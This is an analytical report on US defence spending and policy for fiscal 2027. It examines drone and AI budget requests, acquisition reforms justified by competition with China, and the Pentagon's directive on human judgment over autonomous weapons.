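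The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) groups spending by purpose. The category for deterring China includes $11.7 billion for forces, bases and exercises in the Indo-Pacific and $2 billion in support for Taiwan. Most of the drone and AI money is in the category for rebuilding the military and its suppliers.

The book does use the language of a race for one item, the $46 billion "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers, which is meant to help "win the AI arms race". The passage contains no estimate of who is ahead or by how much. In its reconciliation document, the department argues for the same computers mainly on cost, a reason that would apply equally if China had no AI. It says its offices have been buying separate clusters of chips, which is inefficient, and that it cannot afford to continue doing so.

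Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth came closest to an explicit arms-race justification in his written testimony to Senate appropriators on 12 May, *On the Department of War Budget Request for Fiscal Year 2027* (Hegseth, 2026). He listed autonomous warfare among the areas where competitors were making investments "that must be countered and overcome". He called China's military build-up rapid and formidable but gave no figures, and he did not mention DAWG.

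He also wrote that relations with China were better than they had been for many years, and that the United States wanted to prevent Chinese dominance without dominating China. A force that only has to stop an invasion can be smaller and cheaper than one meant to be superior everywhere, yet he promised in the same testimony superiority "across all warfighting domains".

The claims closest to a measured gap came at a hearing on 5 March, before the budget request. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026), the Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, said that China had captured more than 90 per cent of the world market for small non-military drones and that American drones cost between 5 and 25 times as much as Chinese ones. Owen West, the Pentagon's senior adviser on drones, made the restraint argument in almost its purest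 form, telling the committee that "self-imposed restrictions" and red tape had hindered the United States while its adversaries surged ahead.

Wicker's figures are useful, but they measure a different problem from the one DAWG was supposed to solve. They describe a civilian market, and his main concern was drones under 20 pounds, while he said DAWG would lead on larger attack drones and small unmanned boats. Congress had already provided just over $1 billion for the smallest drones, which Wicker expected to buy 300,000 of them at roughly $3,700 each. There is a real gap in small drones, but at that price DAWG's $54.6 billion request would buy about 15 million of them, far more than closing the gap would take.

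DAWG's director, Major General Steven Marks, cited Rubicon, a unit that Russia created outside its normal command structure to hunt valuable targets with drones. He concluded that the advantage comes from organising well around the technology. This is a good argument for having an office like DAWG, but it has less to do with how much the office should spend.

### From a gap to a sum

A claim about a rival can justify a particular sum if someone sets out the steps that connect the two. Suppose planners estimate that stopping an invasion would take 200,000 attack drones and that US forces have 30,000. Buying the other 170,000 at $50,000 each would cost $8.5 billion, plus the cost of storing, moving and operating them. These numbers are invented, but a committee given real ones could dispute any of them, for example by asking why stopping the invasion would take 200,000 drones or whether jamming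 would reduce the number that reach their targets.

The department gives quantities and unit prices for older weapons. Its reconciliation request included $6.1 billion for the Army to buy 1,429 Patriot interceptors, about $4.3 million each. The department has not published a quantity or unit price for the $16.9 billion for buying unmanned systems.

There are fair reasons for the difference. A published total could help an enemy plan, and the right mix of drones may change before the factories deliver. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who directs force structure and resources for the Joint Staff, told reporters that drone technology on the battlefield evolves in weeks. The department might also have given legislators the missing figures in secret, but the public has no way to know. Senator Slotkin's estimate of 6 to 12 months was for AI in general and can't be used to work out how many drones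 to buy.

Rapid change also makes it harder to defend such a large sum. If nobody knows which drone will work in two years, a department can buy small batches and ask for more money when it learns which ones work. Reconciliation money partly allows this because the department can spend it over several years, but Congress would have to approve the full amount first and would lose the chance to refuse later batches.

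### Questions from Congress

Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, supported the drone effort at the March hearing and agreed that adversaries were "not waiting". But he asked whether the Pentagon was building real industrial capacity or creating demand that companies could not meet. He also asked what had happened to a report, ordered by the president in June 2025, that was meant to identify programmes that unmanned systems could replace at lower cost or with greater effect. Such a comparison would be more useful to a committee judging DAWG than another description of the threat, because it would show what else the money could buy.

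At the April briefing, a reporter asked Hurst whether the yearly bills alone would be enough to carry out the national defence strategy. Hurst replied, "We wouldn't ask for the money if we didn't want it." If reconciliation failed, he said, the department would work out a new approach with the White House and Congress. A comptroller has an incentive not to admit that he could manage with less, so his answer does not show that the money was unnecessary. But he also did not say what the country would be unable to do without the money, which anyone making the restraint argument has to establish.

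Some of the strongest doubts about funding defence through reconciliation came from Republicans who control defence appropriations. Ken Calvert, who chairs the House defence appropriations subcommittee, told Air Force officials on 30 April that he would put priority needs in the base budget or the supplemental. Appropriators have an institutional interest in the choice of method. The Congressional Research Service explains that they lose influence over the defence part of a reconciliation bill because the armed services committees write it.

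Calvert's concern was still reasonable, because reconciliation can leave Congress with less information. The 2025 reconciliation law came without the explanatory statement that normally connects each sum to a budget line. A speaker at a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) nomination hearing on 14 July said members of both parties had been worried about how little the Pentagon told them about that money. The speaker also acknowledged delays in releasing it during 2025 but thought both problems had improved considerably over the previous six months.

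The Senate committee also put pressure on DAWG directly. Section 837 of its defence policy bill would limit DAWG's funds, along with the defence secretary's travel budget, until the department delivered overdue reports to Congress. This would give the department a reason to deliver them, but it is a modest form of oversight because earlier laws already required the reports and the section sets no test for DAWG's drones.

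Both armed services committees and the House appropriators then approved the full $1 billion that the department had requested for DAWG in the base budget. The House Appropriations Committee paired it with $1.4 billion for a task force that defends against small drones. The other $53.6 billion, 98 per cent of the plan, was part of the reconciliation request, none of which was in the three bills. Forecast International ranked DAWG first on its list of the largest losses. Leaving this money out was not a judgement that the claims about rivals were false, because the reconciliation money was never part of the yearly bills.

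### The supplemental and the November statement

The supplemental request for the war with Iran was another possible source of some of the money. Pentagon officials told Congress in the spring that the request might include weapons that were also in the 2027 budget, and that they might then revise the budget. The request came in June and included about $12 billion for drones and other priorities, much less than DAWG alone had sought.

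A claim about rivals is harder to test when the same programme appears in more than one budget request. The programme can appear in one request as a lesson of the Iran war and in another as an answer to China, and different legislators may examine each. This need not be dishonest, since the same drone could be useful in both places. But a committee needs to see the requests together to know whether it is paying for the same need twice.

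Mitch McConnell, the Republican who chairs the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, was to introduce the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a draft of which is dated 15 November. In the accompanying statement, the committee recommends $92 billion more than the yearly request for a group of priorities that includes drone and counter-drone technology. The bill's total almost equals the request, so the committee must have cut about the same amount elsewhere.

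In its statement, the committee warned that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not bring progress in these areas. Its main example was munitions, for which the administration had requested $43.4 billion in one-time money to start multi-year contracts. The committee called this approach "at best, a contradiction in terms". It also pointed out that a stopgap bill does not extend programmes paid for through reconciliation.

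This criticism applies especially to DAWG, which had requested nearly all its money as one-time funding. It also uses the restraint argument against the department's own plan. If the competition with China will last for decades, the base budget is the natural place to fund it.

Fully funding DAWG's $53.6 billion request would use 89 per cent of the $60 billion that the summer's budget resolutions allowed for defence, leaving little for munitions or missile defence. If Congress instead cut every part of the $350 billion request proportionally to fit the $60 billion, DAWG would get about $9.2 billion. With the $1 billion from the yearly bills, it would have roughly 45 times its 2026 funding.

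In mid-November the reconciliation money was still in doubt, and DAWG could not rely on the $1 billion either while the government was running on stopgap funding. Even $1 billion would be more than four times what DAWG received in 2026. With that much growth, Senator Joni Ernst's question about whether Directive 3000.09 could keep pace would become a practical one.

### Counting military AI

DAWG has a budget line, but nobody has a reliable figure for everything the Pentagon spends on AI, mainly because there is no agreed definition of what counts. The figures in the department's budget book support several totals for 2027. The book describes the same $58.5 billion as an investment in AI on one page and in AI and command networks on another.

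| What the total includes | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI research, adding AI to existing systems, and two command and targeting networks | $11.3 billion |
| The official total for AI and command networks, including the new computing centres | $58.5 billion |
| The official total plus autonomous and remotely operated systems | $112.5 billion |
| All of the above plus defences against drones | $133.1 billion |

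The last two rows assume that the department's categories do not overlap. Each total is defensible for some purpose. The smallest leaves out the computers that AI runs on. The largest includes drones that a person steers throughout the flight and interceptors that may contain hardly any AI. In the official briefing, drones and counter-drone weapons alone total about $75 billion, close to the more than $70 billion that DefenseScoop (2026) reported. Hurst's statement about tripling implies about $25 billion for the same group in fiscal 2026, though this too is a figure for drone funding rather than AI funding.

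Some AI is also hidden inside larger purchases. When the Air Force buys an aircraft with software that recognises targets, the aircraft's price usually includes the software. To price the AI separately, the manufacturer would have to say how much of its engineering work was AI, and engineers could reasonably disagree about that.

The reconciliation request contained $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" with every detail classified, so the public doesn't know what the money would buy. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's first inventory of its AI activities left out classified ones.

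Careful counts of the same project can also differ. The department put the AI Arsenal at $46 billion, while the Congressional Research Service listed it at $29.5 billion. The research service probably counted only procurement and research, and left out operation and maintenance. If so, much of the $16.5 billion difference is money for running the computing centres and buying services from companies.

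These problems matter for the restraint argument because people often compare American spending with China's. An official who wants more money can cite the $11.3 billion total, while a critic can cite the $133.1 billion. A comparison would need the same definition for both countries, which is not possible with China's published figures.

### The account that pays for software

The type of money can determine whether a priority remains funded through the year. Operation and maintenance money, which covers fuel, repairs, training and many services, must normally be committed within one year, whereas research and procurement money remains available longer.

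The military often buys command software with operation and maintenance money. A company may sell the software as a subscription that includes updates and support, so a headquarters pays for it from the same account as its fuel. The 2027 budget book lists $2.3 billion for two command networks, the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network. That total does not show how much of each network's cost the commands that use it pay from their operating budgets.

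The Iran war strained those budgets. American forces were fighting by the beginning of March, but the White House did not ask Congress for extra money until 24 June, so for almost four months the department had to pay for the war with money it already had. Wars consume fuel, spare parts and transport first, and operating accounts pay for most of these.

A headquarters might have $100 million for the year, including $10 million for command software. If a war adds $15 million to its fuel and repair bills, it still has to fuel its aircraft and pay its civilian staff. Postponing a software contract is one of the few quick ways to save money, even if the defence secretary has called AI a top priority. A supplemental appropriation may repay the headquarters months later, but by then the contract may have lapsed and the trained users may have moved on.

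How often this happened in 2026 is harder to establish. A software company that reports lost orders has an interest in getting them back, so its report alone is not enough evidence. The department's requests to move money between accounts would be better evidence, as would contract records that show a delayed renewal. Without either, a squeeze on command software is likely given how the accounts work, but its size is unknown.

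DAWG's funding was mismatched with its purpose in a different way. All $54.6 billion was research and development money, although the reconciliation document describes a drive for "mass procurement" and includes leased logistics sites, staff and upkeep. Hurst told reporters that the drone money would go into existing systems. At the same briefing, Whitney emphasised new capabilities and said the department can buy equipment with research money but does not usually buy a large lot of one thing that way.

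Research funding suits an office that expects to try many designs and discard most of them, but it is less suited to equipping an army with large numbers of the same drone and maintaining them for years. Any drone that DAWG finds and the armed services want will still need procurement and operating money from later budgets.

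## Speed as the case for changing how weapons are bought

The Pentagon wants to spend its larger budgets under fewer rules, mainly so that it can buy weapons faster. The argument is that if rivals put new technology into service faster, a rule that slows American buying does the same harm as a decision to build less. In 2022 Major General Cameron Holt, who then oversaw Air Force contracting, said China was acquiring weapons five to six times as fast as the United States. His ratio is very hard to check because outsiders rarely know when a Chinese programme began.

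Even a correct ratio would not show which American rules to drop, or whether rules are the main cause of delay.

### The Acquisition Transformation Strategy

Pete Hegseth announced the main changes in a speech on 7 November 2025, transcribed in Rev's *Hegseth at National War College*. He opened by describing an adversary that governs by five-year plans and crushes new ideas, then said he meant the Pentagon's own bureaucracy, not the Chinese Communist Party. He said he had taken the passage almost word for word from a speech Donald Rumsfeld gave as defence secretary on 10 September 2001. The complaint is much older than worries about Chinese AI, but Hegseth argued that rivals' progress had made it more urgent.

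Hegseth's main target was the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), which the department had set up in 2003, under Rumsfeld. A council of senior officers used it to review each service's requirements, partly to stop the services from buying weapons that duplicated each other or could not work together. Hegseth said that approving a single document often took more than 300 days, by which time the threat had changed. He cancelled the system and told the council to stop approving the services' requirements. The council will instead rank the problems that the services share, and a new board will allocate money to them.

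The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* also changes who is in charge. Previously, a program executive officer managed a group of programmes, but other offices controlled the requirements, much of the money and the technical approvals. Portfolio acquisition executives will replace these officers and can accept lower performance to gain time and, within limits, move money from a failing project to a better one. The first five in the Air Force cover areas such as fighters, weapons and nuclear command, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF puts acquisition on wartime footing*.

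Putting one person in charge makes it easier to end a bad project early. But the department will judge portfolios mainly by how quickly they deliver, and programme leaders will supervise and rate the technical experts who certify their weapons. An engineer who finds a fault late in a programme may have to report it to a boss who is scored on meeting the schedule.

The strategy's first aim is to modernise faster than "our adversaries". It does not name China or estimate how long any rival takes to field a weapon.

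### The 2026 defence act

Congress followed in December 2025 with the NDAA for fiscal 2026. The Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) summarises the new duties. The defence secretary must ensure that the buying system delivers quickly and addresses "evolving threats" as cost-effectively as practicable. Programmes have usually had to meet cost, schedule and performance targets fixed before design began, but the law puts more weight on checking needs with users and through experiments along the way. It also supports the new portfolios, competition and commercial products.

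The general duties that GAO describes do not mention any rival, and they keep cost as a goal alongside speed. Other parts of the act do mention China, for instance in limits on American investment in Chinese technology.

Seven months later, legislators were worried that the Pentagon had not used the flexible powers they had given it over several years, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). The House bill for 2027 would order the department to speed up the previous year's commercial buying reforms. The Senate bill relies more on reports and on travel limits for officials who miss their targets. If the Pentagon was slow to use powers it already had, the law was not the only cause of delay.

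### The AI strategy memo and Memorandum 11

Hegseth applied the same reasoning to AI in the strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He told the department to treat slowness as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means that a system does what its makers and users intend. Hegseth may have meant only agreement between offices, since the memo does not define the word and the surrounding sentences are about measuring speed. He did not estimate either risk.

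The memo criticises models that are "months or years old" and orders the department's AI office to get new models to troops within 30 days of public release. It makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. An office that refuses a request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that is not in statute, and the memo's list of "blockers" includes testing and certification.

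The memo does not name China, though its classified annex may. It states that the United States already leads its adversaries in military use of AI and that American companies are driving the pace of the race. The public text therefore calls on officials to keep up with American companies more than with China.

The same is true of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June and which also covers the intelligence agencies. It replaced an October 2024 memorandum in which President Joe Biden had also told agencies to buy AI faster, and which was accompanied by a framework of prohibited uses. Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and dependence on single suppliers, and wrote that competitors had meanwhile continued to develop military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties.

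Agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to update their procedures so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. The White House describes this as closing a "capability gap", meaning the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Buying rules could well cause such a gap, and it is a good reason to buy faster regardless of how quickly China moves.

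The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) compares the US and China more directly. China turns civilian AI into military tools through state-directed projects, competitions and contracts. Hegseth's memo relies on seven showcase projects, which other parts of the department must follow with projects of their own. The institute considers this a plausible way to get ahead of China by learning and replacing technology faster, but warns that the plan could fail in practice.

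### Other transactions and commercial products

An ordinary defence contract is subject to rules on competition, accounting, audits and intellectual property. An other transaction agreement is exempt from most of them, so the two sides can negotiate much as private companies do. If a company wins a prototype project in a competition and completes it successfully, the Pentagon can usually award it the production work without a new competition.

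In March 2025 Hegseth made these agreements, together with open calls for commercial products, the default for purchases under the department's software route. The November strategy encourages officials to use them more widely and makes commercial products the default for other purchases, as far as the law allows. A legal preference for commercial products had existed for decades and was the basis of Palantir's 2016 lawsuit. The Department of War now wants to track how well its officials follow it. The department again points to American industry, where it says commercial firms are advancing faster than traditional arms makers.

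### One purchase by the old and new routes

Suppose a headquarters wants an AI assistant to help it plan supply convoys.

| Step | Old route | New route |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the need | Often more than 300 days for one document | Officers describe a problem and companies propose answers; no set time |
| Find the money | More than two years from first planning to the budget year | A reserve fund for promising projects, or the same budget process as before |
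| Award the contract | From under a month to more than four years | 60 to 90 days, the target of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit |
| Let users try it | No standard time | Within six months, for the seven showcase projects |
| Update the model | Models can be months or years old | Within 30 days of public release |
| Whole process | Three to eight years | Within a year |

The figures for the whole process come from Hegseth. The range for old contracts comes from an earlier GAO study of 129 weapons contracts, and its low end shows that the ordinary rules sometimes allowed a quick award. Most of the times in the last column are targets, so the table mostly compares past times with planned ones.

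The 300-day wait under JCIDS makes the old route look slower than it was for software. Since 2020 the Pentagon has had a separate route for software, with shorter requirements documents. Hegseth himself said the department's innovation groups existed to get around JCIDS. A well-advised headquarters could therefore have avoided much of the wait before he abolished JCIDS.

Some purchases since the memo have been fast. Emil Michael told the Senate Armed Services Committee in May that within a few months the department had signed agreements with virtually all the leading AI companies to put their products on classified networks. These companies already had working products, so buying from them is a much easier test of the new approach than buying a weapon that nobody has yet built.

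### What makes programmes late

GAO's 2026 review covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes, which together will cost more than $2.4 trillion. Major programmes now take over 12 years on average from official start to a first usable capability. The 43 that had already delivered that capability took about 11 years, and 17 that had not yet done so were expected to take about 12.4 years.

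Saving 300 days would shorten a 12-year programme by about 7 per cent. If a programme needed three such approvals one after another, the saving would be about a fifth. GAO starts counting when a programme officially begins, so some of the time spent on requirements comes on top of the 12 years. Abolishing JCIDS could therefore shorten programmes noticeably, but most of their time is spent on other things.

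Much of the time it takes to buy a weapon goes on developing technology that does not yet work. Congress created a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2016. It was meant for prototypes and weapons that the Defense Department could finish within five years. Of the 40 large programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technology. The F-15EX fighter, which entered with proven technology, reached full-rate production within five years.

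Requirements cause delay in two ways. Officials often fix them years in advance, so engineers may spend a decade building something that is out of date when it arrives. Construction can also start before the design is settled. The Navy ordered six Constellation-class frigates for more than $3.4 billion before the shipbuilder had completed the basic and functional design, and cancelled four of them in November 2025. A shorter approval process would help with the first problem but might make the second worse.

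GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) explains that the budget process makes the department secure long-term funding before it fully understands what a programme will involve. Officials then hurry to sign large contracts, partly to keep the money from going to another programme. GAO calls the result "fail slow", because a rushed programme can run for years before anyone admits that it is not working. One example is a new control system for GPS satellites, which the Space Force cancelled in April 2026 after 13 years and more than $7 billion.

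Late appropriations also cause delays, because the Pentagon cannot normally start new programmes under stopgap funding. In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) argues that the Iran war's drain on operating accounts has become the main obstacle to AI software, and notes that the White House's emergency request in June contained no dedicated money for it. He acknowledges that his company, Onebrief, sells planning software to the military. Most of the programmes GAO surveyed also reported difficulties with their acquisition workforce, and most were not replacing staff who had left.

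The reforms therefore remove some causes of delay, such as slow approvals and rigid requirements, but they do much less about late budgets. GAO wants a stricter rule for the fast route, requiring programmes to start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon has agreed.

### How the faster routes have performed

The Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System, a headset that projects maps and targets in front of a soldier's eyes, is the best warning that faster buying methods do not guarantee usable equipment. The Army began the programme in 2018 with an other transaction agreement and used the middle-tier route, two of the main tools that reformers recommend. GAO reports that the programme, estimated to cost $1.8 billion, had delivered nothing that soldiers could use in combat after eight years and three versions. Nearly 10,000 headsets of the first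 two versions will go into storage, though testers may use some of them.

Buying quickly did not cause all of these problems, since the technology was difficult and a slower programme might have failed too. But the Army bought thousands of headsets before it had one that soldiers could use. By contrast, the leading commercial companies that GAO holds up as models review each project at least every six months and make their largest investments only after they have a basic product that works.

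Other results are mixed. Since 2018, four of the programmes GAO examined have entered the middle tier to field a weapon rather than build a prototype, and only one has fully moved into production. The combined cost of 16 middle-tier programmes fell by 1 per cent in a year, while 46 of 72 conventional major programmes became more expensive. However, many of the middle-tier figures leave out later work needed before troops can use the weapon.

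LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that costs about $35,000, is a better example for reformers. Hoff, in *America Can't Win Tomorrow's Wars with Yesterday's Defense Budget*, reports that it went from concept to fielding in 18 months, and American forces used it against Iran. Its engineers had a proven design to copy, the Iranian Shahed drone. Most of the 18 months also came before the November 2025 strategy, so LUCAS shows that the Pentagon could sometimes move fast under the old rules.

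### China's own weapons buying

China builds some weapons faster than the United States. Its J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about six years after its first flight, while the American F-35 took more than eight. But the early J-20s flew with Russian engines because the Chinese engine intended for them was not ready. China also builds warships quickly, but it has help from a shipbuilding industry that produces more than half of the world's merchant shipping, and American contract reform would not create a similar industry.

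Corruption has damaged Chinese procurement badly. In July 2023 the PLA's equipment department asked the public to report corrupt purchases going back to October 2017. Li Shangfu had run the department for most of that period before becoming defence minister. He lost that post within months, and in 2024 the Communist Party expelled him, accusing him of taking and paying bribes. Bloomberg reported that American intelligence had found Chinese missiles filled with water instead of fuel.

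The investigations then caused further delays. SIPRI found that the arms revenues of the largest Chinese weapons companies fell by 10 per cent in 2024, which it linked to contracts that the government had postponed or cancelled over corruption. This is good evidence that China has not escaped the delays that American officials complain about, though it is a weak guide to the 2030s because the purges may eventually make Chinese procurement more efficient.

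For military AI, the best comparison is with the PLA's procurement requests from 2023 and 2024. Many were for small projects to be delivered within three to six months. Hegseth set a similar deadline, giving his showcase projects six months to produce a first demonstration. Neither deadline shows how many projects worked.

### The lesson of Ukraine

Hegseth summarised the reformers' case when he said the department meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Some purchases will fail, but troops will be less likely to face a modern enemy with old equipment. Soldiers also die because a weapon is still awaiting approval, but nobody holds hearings about those deaths.

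The war in Ukraine is the strongest evidence for this view. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that the American satellite-guided Excalibur artillery shell was about 70 per cent effective when Ukraine first used it, but 6 per cent effective six weeks later, after Russia had learned to jam its guidance. If an army needed 300 days to approve a change to the shell, its enemy could adapt seven times in that period.

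Senator Joni Ernst told the May hearing that in Ukraine the time from innovation to battlefield use had shrunk from months to minutes. Only small changes, such as new software or a different radio frequency, can be made in minutes. These are the changes that matter most for drones and the easiest to free from procurement rules, because the army already has the weapon and only has to update it. Ukraine's experience supports the 30-day target for new models much better than it supports ordering ships before their designs are finished.

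Ukrainian engineers also learn within days whether a change works, because soldiers use it against a real enemy. A peacetime army has to get that feedback from trials. The Army's new innovation programme seems designed with this in mind. One of its principles is that speed matters more than perfection, but the others are to let soldiers try equipment early and to confirm that they want it before investing on a large scale. The Army could have avoided storing thousands of headsets if it had followed that last principle in 2018.

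Hegseth also said that an "85% solution" today is better than a perfect one that never arrives. Whether it is better depends on what the missing 15 per cent is. Soldiers can work around a drone with a shorter range than they wanted, but not one that sometimes mistakes their own vehicles for the enemy's. Experts cited in PBS News' *Hegseth delivers remarks at National War College* warned that the changes could reduce transparency and produce weapons that do not work as expected.

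### Price, competition and dependence on one supplier

The Truth in Negotiations Act requires a company to give the government accurate cost data on contracts above a certain value when there is too little competition to keep the price fair. The Department of War plans to apply the act less, arguing that stronger competition will control costs and quality. But the act already exempts contracts where there is real competition, so relaxing it matters most when there is only one supplier, which is when the government most needs the data.

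In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the manufacturer TransDigm had earned excess profit on 46 of the 47 spare parts auditors examined. Almost all the contracts were too small for the act to apply. Collecting cost data does take time, and some commercial firms avoid defence work because of it. The strategy does not estimate how many days the department would save, so legislators cannot compare the time gained with the money at risk.

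Reformers answer that the old rules failed to protect competition. The number of prime contractors fell from 51 after the Cold War to five, and complicated rules favour companies that can afford large legal departments. Hoff adds that less than 1 per cent of Pentagon contract spending goes to the leading defence technology firms. Her figure shows that new companies remain small, but not that they would deliver faster with more of the money. In *The Pentagon Is Overhauling the Defense Acquisitions Process*, the law firm Steptoe expects the overhaul to make room for new companies without ending existing monopolies or solving supply chain problems.

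Faster buying can also create new monopolies. In August 2025 the Army combined 75 contracts into a single agreement with Palantir, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. One agreement is quicker to use than 75 and can bring bulk discounts. But as more units store their data and train their staff on one company's software, a rival product has to be much better to justify switching.

Trump's June memorandum warns against this kind of dependence, and Hegseth has promised to keep at least two qualified suppliers for critical components. The strategy also calls for modular designs, which would let the Pentagon replace one company's part without rebuilding the whole system. These protections are sensible, but a second supplier adds expense and often delay at the start of a programme, so an executive judged mainly on speed will be tempted to do without one.

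## Testing, weapons review and rules on human control

Procurement rules mostly protect money, while rules on testing and human control are meant to stop a weapon from failing in battle or killing the wrong people. Officials have used the restraint argument against these rules too. In May 2026, Emil Michael told senators that Directive 3000.09 needed updating, partly because of what adversaries could now do. The directive is less strict than that complaint suggests, and very little public evidence shows how much delay it causes.

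### Which weapons need senior review

The current version of the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) distinguishes autonomous weapons, which select their own targets, from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select targets one by one or as a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model.

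The directive bans neither type. It requires a senior review for autonomous weapons but exempts much of what armed forces already use.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that searches an area and attacks any enemy tank it finds | Yes | It selects its own targets |
| Drone that homes in on a tank its operator has chosen | No | A person selects the target |
| Ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor can stop it | No | It defends a crewed ship against objects, under supervision |
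| The same gun, set to fire at people | Yes | The exception covers only equipment as targets |
| Jammer that chooses which enemy radios to disrupt | No | It uses no lethal or physical force, and only against equipment |
| Cyber weapon, or unarmed surveillance drone | No | The directive does not apply to it |

The directive makes an exception for defensive guns and missiles because a crew facing thirty incoming missiles has no time to approve each shot. It therefore already covers the most obvious cases in which people are too slow.

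Weapons of this exempt type have killed friendly forces by mistake. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot defends against aircraft and missiles under an operator's supervision, so a new system like it would probably not need senior review today. The directive still requires realistic testing and a legal review for exempt weapons.

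### What the reviewers check

Senior officials review a new autonomous weapon twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. Before troops receive it, it needs approval again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael holds the research and engineering post, so he is one of the three people who decide whether the department may develop a new autonomous weapon.

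At the development stage, officials check whether the design lets commanders exercise judgment over the use of force. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commanders intended, or stop or ask an operator for further input. The design must account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The officials also want a preliminary legal review and a plan for realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who tries to interfere.

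Officials need to see test results before a weapon is fielded. Operators must be able to tell what the weapon is doing and switch it off, and engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The department must also have trained the troops and completed the legal review.

The directive calls for developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the military objective. It explicitly rejects minimising risk by never attacking anything, and it leaves the three officials to decide what level is acceptable.

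Software updates are a harder problem. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those officials approved. A drone may need new software every month to overcome jamming. If each version counted as a substantial change, the drone could be awaiting approval for most of its service life. Most updates would need only further testing, much of it automated, if officials approved a wide enough range of changes at the start. A clearer rule on updates could save time without weakening the rest of the directive.

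### What human judgment requires

The best-known part of the directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase it does not define. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), explains that it calls for broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control. An officer who studies an area and decides to send a drone there may therefore meet the requirement, even if the drone later picks its own target.

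Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. A defence official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". People usually take "in the loop" to mean that someone approves each attack. The directive does not require this, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can attack without such approval. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to use the weapon.

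The distinction weakens Michael's example of an interceptor in space that has no time to wait for human approval, because Directive 3000.09 does not require approval of each shot. The interceptor might well need senior review, since it is hard to call an interception over China local defence, but that review would take place long before any missile was launched. If a commander's rules of engagement required approval of each shot, revising the directive would not remove the delay.

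### Waivers and the ordered revision

When the military need is urgent, any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the review. This makes it harder to blame the directive for leaving troops without a weapon during a war. The waiver is less useful in peacetime, when a shortage may not look urgent until it is too late to correct.

Congress has gradually required more information about how the department uses the directive. Since the 2026 NDAA, the department has had to notify the defence committees within 30 days of a waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. An earlier law requires yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the 2026 act also added legal reviews to those reports. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the notification law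 does not require the department to update the committees if a waiver lasts longer than expected.

Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave Pete Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told him to review it every year after that. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) described the order as a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails. As of early December, the department does not appear to have announced a revised directive, though it may have changed the policy without publicising it. A 2023 law requires the department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change.

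The order cites the rapid progress of AI as the reason for the annual review. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, added an arms-race reason, telling NOTUS that any policy would be outdated within six months and that the discussion had to include "what the adversaries are doing". Both are good reasons to review the directive often, but they don't show that a new version should be looser, because faster change can also create new ways for a weapon to fail.

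Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons in service can act autonomously but are semi-autonomous only because policy tells troops to use them that way. Supporters of the restraint argument could reasonably see this as capability the country has paid for and does not use. But it also means the country could adopt full autonomy fairly quickly if a rival did, provided it had already tested the autonomous mode and trained troops to use it.

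Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, has used the danger from rivals to argue for caution. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the revised directive would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops. He warned that an accident could lead another country to restrict American access to its bases or airspace. That, he wrote, would give an adversary a reason to cause an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. He cited no case in which this had happened. Still, jamming and deception are normal in war, and a weapon that an enemy can fool is a military weakness as well as a danger to civilians.

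### The Pentagon's independent tester

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), in 1983 because an armed service that wants a weapon may judge it too leniently. The services run most of the tests themselves, but DOT&E approves the test plans for major programmes, watches the tests and reports on the results to the defence secretary and Congress. A major programme normally cannot enter full production until it has completed realistic operational tests and the director has reported on them.

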